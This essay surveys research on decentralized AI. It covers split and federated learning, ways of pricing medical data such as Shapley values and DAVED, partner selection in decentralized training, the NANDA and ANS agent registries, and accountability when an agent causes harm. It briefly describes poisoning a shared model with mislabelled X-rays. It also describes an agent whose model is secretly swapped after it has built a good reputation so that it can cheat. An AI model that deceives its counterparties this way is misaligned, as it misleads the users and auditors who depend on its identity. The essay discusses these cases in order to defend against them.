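Privacy also makes bad data harder to detect. If a clinic mislabels its X-rays, by accident or to sabotage a competitor's model, someone in an ordinary project could open the files and check. Khan and Michalas note that in split learning the server has only the smashed data and cannot independently check the labels. Images that an attacker has altered slightly but labeled correctly are even harder to catch.

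Anonymity makes this worse because nobody knows whom to hold responsible. If a network bans an anonymous participant for poisoning a model, or for free riding (taking the shared model without contributing anything useful), the same person can return under another name. Singh and colleagues suggest reputation scores, checks on each update before the network accepts it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

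Participants need a lasting identity to build a reputation, so they give up some anonymity. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a clinic ran the agreed calculation on its X-rays, but not that a radiologist read them correctly. The white paper's well-resourced "super-nodes" could enforce the rules, but whoever ran them would have some of the power that decentralization is supposed to spread.

### What an X-ray archive is worth

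Any market for this data needs a way to price it. In their 2019 paper, Raskar and colleagues distinguished a dataset's absolute value on its own, its relative value compared with another dataset, and its conditional value to a buyer who already has some data. They also separated the information's value for a task from the price someone might pay because of supply, demand and speculation.

Their five pricing guidelines are liquidity, traceability, consent, neutrality and recourse. Liquidity means the price should track how data gains or loses value as it ages. Traceability concerns whether an owner sells the data once or to several buyers. Consent requires a record of what the owner has agreed to over time, and neutrality requires open access for all buyers. Recourse lets owners call their data back. This is particularly hard once a buyer has trained a model, because deleting an X-ray doesn't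 delete what the model learned from it. Five years later, Singh and colleagues still listed verifying such "unlearning" among the challenges.

An invented example shows why conditional value matters. Three hospitals have X-ray archives, A, B and C. A model trained on only A or only B is worth 60, and one trained on only C is worth 40. A and B cover similar patients, so a model trained on both is worth only 65. C covers different patients, so a model trained on C and either A or B is worth 100. A model trained on all three is worth 105.

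One way to divide the 105 is by Shapley values, an idea from game theory. Each archive's share is the value it adds to the model when the archives are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 5 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 5 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 5 | 40 |
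| C, B, A | 5 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 32.5 | 32.5 | 40 |

C is worth the least alone but earns the most. A buyer who already owns A, however, would gain 5 from B and 40 from C, and has no reason to consider the averages. Shapley values are better for dividing the proceeds of a finished model among a group than for deciding what to buy next.

They also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation requires the value of a model trained on each combination of archives. Three archives have seven combinations, but thirty have over a billion. Programmers use approximations, but these can be slow too.

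The calculation also requires access to all the data before anyone has paid for it, which leads to a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow identified. Buyers can't judge information without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. A hospital that sends its X-rays to a company for evaluation can't make sure the company deletes its copies.

### Valuing data without full access

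Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024), again with Raskar as last author, propose a way around this in *DAVED* (Data Acquisition via Experimental Design). Their buyer has a fixed budget and wants to buy the training images that would help most in diagnosing a few particular X-rays.

The method uses ideas from the statistics of planning experiments. An existing AI model first reduces each image to a list of features. If a simple linear model can predict the diagnosis from these features, the expected error on the buyer's image depends on the choice of training images through the quantity *x*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*x*, where *x* is the buyer's list of features and *M* is a matrix that summarizes how the features of the chosen training images vary. The error is small when the training images vary widely in the features that stand out in the buyer's image. The formula contains no diagnoses, so sellers don't have to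 reveal their images' diagnoses before the sale.

Each seller can use the formula to score its own images against the buyer's. The platform picks the image that would reduce the error most for its price, receives that image's features, updates the matrix and repeats. The sellers don't share the rest of their archives.

Most competing methods instead test candidate data on a small set of examples with known answers. Lu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this is no better than training on those examples alone, without the purchased data.

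They tested the method on public datasets with 100 simulated buyers. One task was to estimate a child's bone age in months from a hand X-ray, with about 12,000 images for sale and budgets of up to 100 images. DAVED's mean squared error was 785, compared with 1,020 for the best competing method and 1,309 for random selection, which correspond to typical errors of about 28, 32 and 36 months. DAVED chose better images, but an error of more than two years is too large for a useful diagnosis. It also did best on skin images and drug reviews. On hospital stays, it did best with 35,000 records for sale, but four other methods did better with 1,000.

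DAVED only partly solves Arrow's problem. The platform sees the features of every image it selects, and the sellers need the buyer's features to calculate their scores. Features are the output of a neural network, much like smashed data, so an attacker might be able to rebuild images from them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal privacy guarantee. The formula also doesn't use diagnoses, so a seller with unusual X-rays and wrong labels could score very well.

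### When one person's sale affects another

Sellers could do badly even in a market with perfect pricing tools. In the invented example, B's archive is worth 60 to a buyer who has nothing but only 5 to a buyer who already has A's, so B has little bargaining power once A has sold.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, analyze a version of this problem that also involves privacy. When one person sells data, the buyer learns something about similar people. If a woman sells her genetic data, for example, the buyer learns a good deal about her sister. The sister then has less privacy left to protect, so she will accept a lower price for her own data. In their model, this lowers prices and leads people to share too much. Under some conditions, people would be better off overall if the market closed. Competition between platforms doesn't fix the problem and may make it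 worse.

This is a serious objection to Raskar's approach because it applies even if every seller consents and every buyer is honest. The 2019 paper's consent guideline protects the woman who sells her data but doesn't protect her sister.

But the effect isn't always harmful. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), another theoretical paper, finds that this depends on what people's data has in common. If customers have the same tastes, a seller can learn about one customer from the others, which may leave that customer worse off. If they share only a source of error, like people who weigh themselves on the same faulty scale, the others' data helps each of them interpret their own. Medical data probably has both effects, since records from similar patients can reveal a person's risks to an insurer and also improve their diagnosis.

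Acemoglu and colleagues propose sending data through a mediator, and Singh and colleagues suggest that patients could form data cooperatives or unions to bargain on their behalf. A union could stop its members from undercutting each other, but it would also be an intermediary, and the white paper proposes a "brokerless" market. Members would have to trust the union, which could become powerful if it succeeded.

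### Who would buy the data

Lu and colleagues simulated their buyers, and both economics papers are theoretical. A working market needs customers who buy again because the data improved their models. The number of contributors to a network such as Vana's, which Raskar advises, measures only supply. Revenue from repeat buyers would be better evidence of demand, after subtracting anything the market's own operators or investors paid to get it started.

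Such a market would also have to compete with ordinary contracts, like the one between Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. A large hospital can show a developer a sample under a confidentiality agreement and sue if the developer misuses it. This is a workable answer to Arrow's paradox for anyone who can afford lawyers. A clinic with a few hundred X-rays usually can't afford them, so small owners have the most to gain from a market. The 2019 paper's warning that data can cost more to collect than anyone will pay for it also matters most for these owners.

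## Whether agents of many owners can work together without a central operator

Before a clinic with a few hundred X-rays can train a model with others, it has to find suitable partners. In federated learning, the coordinating server finds them. Singh and colleagues object that such a server gives a few organizations control over who gets access and makes everyone else fit their interests to the coordinator's. They want a "coordinatorless" network but acknowledge that someone still has to do the coordinator's work.

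### Orchestration without an orchestrator

The main proposal is for participants to choose each other. A clinic, for example, would look for partners whose data resembles or complements its own, who have computing power to spare and whose past contributions were useful. Groups would form around a task and divide the work. The rules would have to stop participants from choosing partners in order to reconstruct those partners' private data.

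Singh and colleagues point out that most federated methods require everyone to train the same kind of model, which a clinic with old computers may not be able to run. They also note that slow participants hold up the training, but leaving them out gives too much weight to people with good internet connections.

The well-resourced "super-nodes" that would protect the network against bad actors would also help to coordinate it. They would organize training across different devices and check the quality of models without access to private data. A super-node that does all this looks a lot like the coordinator it replaces, so the arrangement is an improvement only if there are several super-nodes and a clinic can easily switch between them.

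Switching requires shared standards. Singh and colleagues propose three layers: one for secure computation and data exchange, one for training and checking models, and one for particular fields such as health care. This top layer would reuse existing formats, such as DICOM for medical images. They want a body like the World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains the web's standards, to look after the system.

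Crowd UX, their name for the interface, would hide most of this from users. They compare it to a navigation app, and to browsers and domain names, which helped the internet spread even though it could have worked without them. A doctor might ask for help with a rare disease, and the interface would recommend suitable data, models and partners and explain why. The white paper has little on how to build it. Whoever ran a popular interface would have considerable power over which partners most people see first, in a network that is supposed to have no coordinator.

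### Experiments on choosing partners

In *Unlocking Collective Intelligence in Decentralized AI*, a thesis Raskar supervised, Gupta (2024) asked which partners each participant should communicate with and when choosing them at random works. Later experiments from the group suggest that random choice is hard to improve on. For *SONAR*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), including Singh and Raskar, built a system for testing networks in which participants train their own models and average them with their partners' models.

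A supplement, *Benchmarking topology and collaboration in Decentralized Machine Learning*, gives the detailed results. On a score based on accuracy over the whole training run, participants who trained alone got 44.5, those who picked one similar partner per round got 47.3, and those who picked one at random got 54.9. With three partners, random choice scored 56.2 and choosing similar partners scored 52.8. The researchers repeated each test only three times and the scores varied a lot between runs, so the ranking is tentative.

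They attribute the weak result for similarity to "collaborator collapse." If two clinics with similar models average them, the models become even more similar, so the clinics keep choosing each other in later rounds. They end up fitting their own combined data too closely and learn nothing from the other clinics. Picking at random from a list of the most similar participants helps, but a short list leads to the same collapse and a long one brings in irrelevant partners.

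Similarity matters when participants can identify it correctly. In one test using tissue slides from several hospitals, the researchers told each of 45 participants who else had slides from the same hospital. Choosing partners from that group raised the score by 22% over random choice. Choosing similar partners also helped with pictures of objects, but with handwritten digits, random choice did better in small groups. Real participants wouldn't have this information, and the methods that try to infer it did not beat random choice.

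The number of partners matters too. Yuan, Shi and colleagues found that sparse networks, such as a ring in which everyone has two neighbors, could sometimes match densely connected ones with much less communication. Sparse networks also lost less accuracy when some participants were malicious. In another test, 18 participants each held one image of a digit. An attacker could reconstruct all 18 images when everyone was connected to everyone else, but had more difficulty with fewer links.

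These experiments all used the same small neural network, so they don't test cooperation between different kinds of models. Yuan, Le and colleagues (2025) ran a related system, SONAR Web, on real devices and networks and found that it handled uneven connections. So training without a coordinator is possible, but nobody in the group has yet shown a reliable way for strangers to pick the right partners.

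### How one agent finds another

Agents have a similar problem. They have to find an unfamiliar agent, decide whether to trust it and agree on a deal, though they don't need to average their models. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar and colleagues argue that the domain name system (DNS) is poorly suited to this. Changes to DNS records take minutes or hours to spread, while agents may move between servers every few seconds. The certificate that secures a website also proves only who controls the domain, not how an agent behaves.

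They propose a small index that rarely changes, with the details stored elsewhere. Take the 70-year-old woman from rural India whose agent is planning her trip to a festival. If her agent already knows the name of a hotel's agent, the lookup has five steps:

1. Her agent sends the name to the NANDA Index. The index returns a short signed record with an identifier, links to further information and a time limit after which her agent must check again.
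2. Her agent follows a link to the hotel agent's AgentFacts. This signed document lists what the agent can do, who provides it, which country's rules cover it and what audits it has passed. A third party can host a copy, so that the hotel doesn't learn who is reading it.
3. Her agent checks the credentials in the document: who signed them, whether they have expired and whether the issuer has revoked them. It could accept only certain issuers, or insist on two independent audits.
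4. It finds the hotel agent's current address. The document may list fixed addresses that stay valid for one to six hours, addresses that change every 5 to 15 minutes, or a routing service that picks the best server at that moment.
5. The two agents connect, authenticate and talk directly. They don't need the index again until the session expires.

The trip needs much more than this. Her agent probably won't know the name of a suitable hotel, and the index records are too small to support a search for rooms near a clinic. AgentFacts documents include search terms, but someone would have to collect them from across the web, and Raskar and colleagues leave open whether the index should allow that. To buy the train ticket, her agent needs a payment system the railway accepts and a spending limit she has set. To bargain over the room, both agents must express offers and acceptances in the same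 way. For the menu, her agent has to tell the hotel about her condition, so the private lookup in step 2 protects her only until then.

The design also has some unresolved problems. Raskar and colleagues limit each index record to 120 bytes, but the three web addresses in their own sample record take up more than 150 characters. They promise that issuers can revoke a credential in under a second, but this works only if a user's agent checks the issuer's list every time instead of relying on a saved copy. In their sample AgentFacts document, Salesforce certifies its own translation agent.

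### What already runs

Some of this already exists. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes an index with a web page for browsing agents and an interface for other software. It supports sign-in with a Google account, which is convenient but a little awkward for a project meant to reduce dependence on large companies. In their 2026 talk, Raskar and Gorskikh explained how an individual without a domain can fill in a form on a site called Host39, get a web address for an agent and publish the agent to the index. They also described a "message box" that checks senders, filters spam and holds messages until the agent is ready.

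They test the interactions between agents mainly in NandaTown, an open-source simulator small enough to run on a laptop. It divides the agentic web into twelve parts, such as identity, payments and negotiation, and lets a developer replace one part and see how that affects the rest. The experiments include price negotiations between buyers and sellers, auctions, voting, reaching consensus and supply chains. The agents can follow simple scripts or use AI models.

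A simulator like this can help find where a protocol breaks, but it can't show how fast or reliable a real network would be. By default, NandaTown delivers messages with no delay and uses a temporary in-memory registry instead of the live NANDA Index.

| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| Listing and browsing agents in the NANDA Index | Running |
| Markets, auctions and votes among many agents | Simulated in NandaTown |
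| Connecting agents to existing domains through DNS | Proposed in a draft standard |
| Worldwide updates in under a second | Design goal, with no published measurements in *Beyond DNS* |
| Calculating reputation scores without a central party | Future work |
| Settling disputes across countries | Future work |

Project NANDA went further in its 2025 report on AI in business, claiming that early experiments show procurement agents finding new suppliers and negotiating terms on their own. The sentence doesn't name a company or give a result. A table in the report classes negotiation bots as "early pilots" and the full orchestration of procurement as a failure. The interviews with 52 organizations are mostly about how companies adopt AI tools, not whether agents of separate companies can trade. The report is therefore poor evidence that the agentic web has arrived, and NANDA had an interest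 in the answer, since it used the report to promote its own framework as part of the solution.

Raskar and Gorskikh's talk gives no figures for how many agents have found each other through the index and completed a purchase. Those figures would be more informative than the number of agents listed, since filling in a form to list an agent takes little effort.

### Whether a few companies would take over

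Singh and colleagues concede that decentralized systems can recentralize over time. Cryptocurrency was supposed to let people pay each other without a bank, but many users keep their coins with large exchanges, which now have enormous control. The white paper recommends keeping entry easy and using open standards and formats that don't lock users in, so that newcomers can challenge whoever is dominant.

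The NANDA Index is designed to accommodate large companies. Raskar and colleagues call it a "quilt" of registries. A company can list its agents individually, or list only its own agent store and require everyone to go through it. This makes it easier to get companies such as Google and Salesforce to join. But if most entries led to a few agent stores, the index would be open only in a formal sense. Search could have the same effect even if every agent had its own entry, because a hotel that doesn't appear in the most popular search service will get few bookings.

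Raskar himself is pessimistic, as his "nine out of 10 paths" remark shows. According to Walsh, he compared the likely outcome to social media, which a handful of companies control, and to PowerPoint and Keynote, which are not compatible. He thinks the web of agents can still be kept open, but that time is running out.

The NANDA Index also has competition. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced its intent to launch the Agent Name Service (ANS). Executives from GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Cisco and Salesforce endorsed it. ANS builds on the DNS, so a company would identify its agents through domain names it already owns. Parts of it are in use. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, offers a working registry, and *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS*, from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft, explains how MuleSoft customers can register and verify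 agents there.

The two projects disagree about whether the DNS can handle AI agents. Raskar and colleagues say it gets 10 billion lookups a day and argue that it could not handle billions of agents that keep changing. The Linux Foundation puts the load at more than 100 million lookups a second, which is over 8 trillion a day. The two groups may be counting different things, and it is easier to answer many lookups than to distribute many changes. But NANDA avoids most changes to its index by keeping the details in separate documents, and a system built on the DNS could do the same. The documents in the *Beyond DNS* examples are at ordinary web addresses, which computers find through the DNS anyway.

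NANDA's better argument is that a person with one agent can get a listing without buying a domain, whereas ANS ties identity to domain ownership. The advantage is modest because domains are cheap and a service could offer free names under its own domain, much as Host39 does with web addresses.

Raskar's larger aim could still be achieved if ANS wins. Its backers also promise open standards and no central control, and Cisco employees helped write *Beyond DNS*. Which registry wins matters less than whether an agent can move to another one and take its name, credentials and reputation with it. If it can't, the first registry to become popular will be hard to leave, whoever runs it. An agent named under its owner's own domain could keep that name fairly easily, but it would lose any reputation that only one company can calculate.

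It also isn't clear that the web ever worked without a central operator. Raskar compares the identity services that agents need to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a single organization that manages domain names for the whole internet. The web stayed open partly because ICANN doesn't compete with the websites it serves. A neutral operator with narrow powers may be a more realistic goal for agents than no operator.

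### Who is responsible when an agent does harm

Suppose the hotel's agent promises a suitable menu, the kitchen serves something else and the woman falls ill. The hotel may blame the company that built its agent, which may blame the developer of the AI model. The auditor who certified the agent may say it worked properly at the time. Fault is harder to trace when no one is in charge. Singh and colleagues call combining anonymity with reliable records an open research problem.

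A signed identity helps establish whose agent made the promise, but not whether the agent is honest. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe how an owner could register a valid identity, build up a good reputation and then secretly replace the agent's model. *ANS v2* (2026), a draft of the Agent Name Service standard, similarly warns that a certificate can remain valid even if the code has changed since the audit.

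Ramil and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model and a record of its usual behavior, so that others can notice a swap. They would also link each action to a responsible person, who authorizes the agent for a limited time and within a budget. Their security proofs depend on assumptions they state. Comparing an agent with its past behavior would presumably not catch one that had cheated from the start.

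Audit trails could settle some disputes. *Beyond DNS* and *ANS v2* both call for logs that make later tampering evident. In the hotel case, a log could show what the agent promised and which version of it was running, but not what the kitchen served. Someone would still have to decide who pays. If the hotel is in another country, a court there would also have to accept the log as evidence and enforce a judgment.

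Reputation scores are cheaper than lawsuits and could help customers avoid bad agents. But they work best for agents that make many small deals. An owner can behave well for a year and then cheat on one large transaction, and the victim would have no warning from a score based on past deals. Raskar and colleagues advise recalculating scores for each new session and using several sources for high-risk agents, such as those in health care. These measures would help only if someone had already reported the problem.

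Raskar also expects a market for insurance, repair and legal services, since agents will make mistakes, get sued and degrade over time. Insurance may be the most practical of these for the woman in his example. An insurer could pay her medical bill first and argue with the hotel's insurer afterward, as car insurers do. But to set a premium, an insurer would need to know how often agents like the hotel's cause harm and how much the damage costs. It would also have to notice when an agent's owner changes its model.
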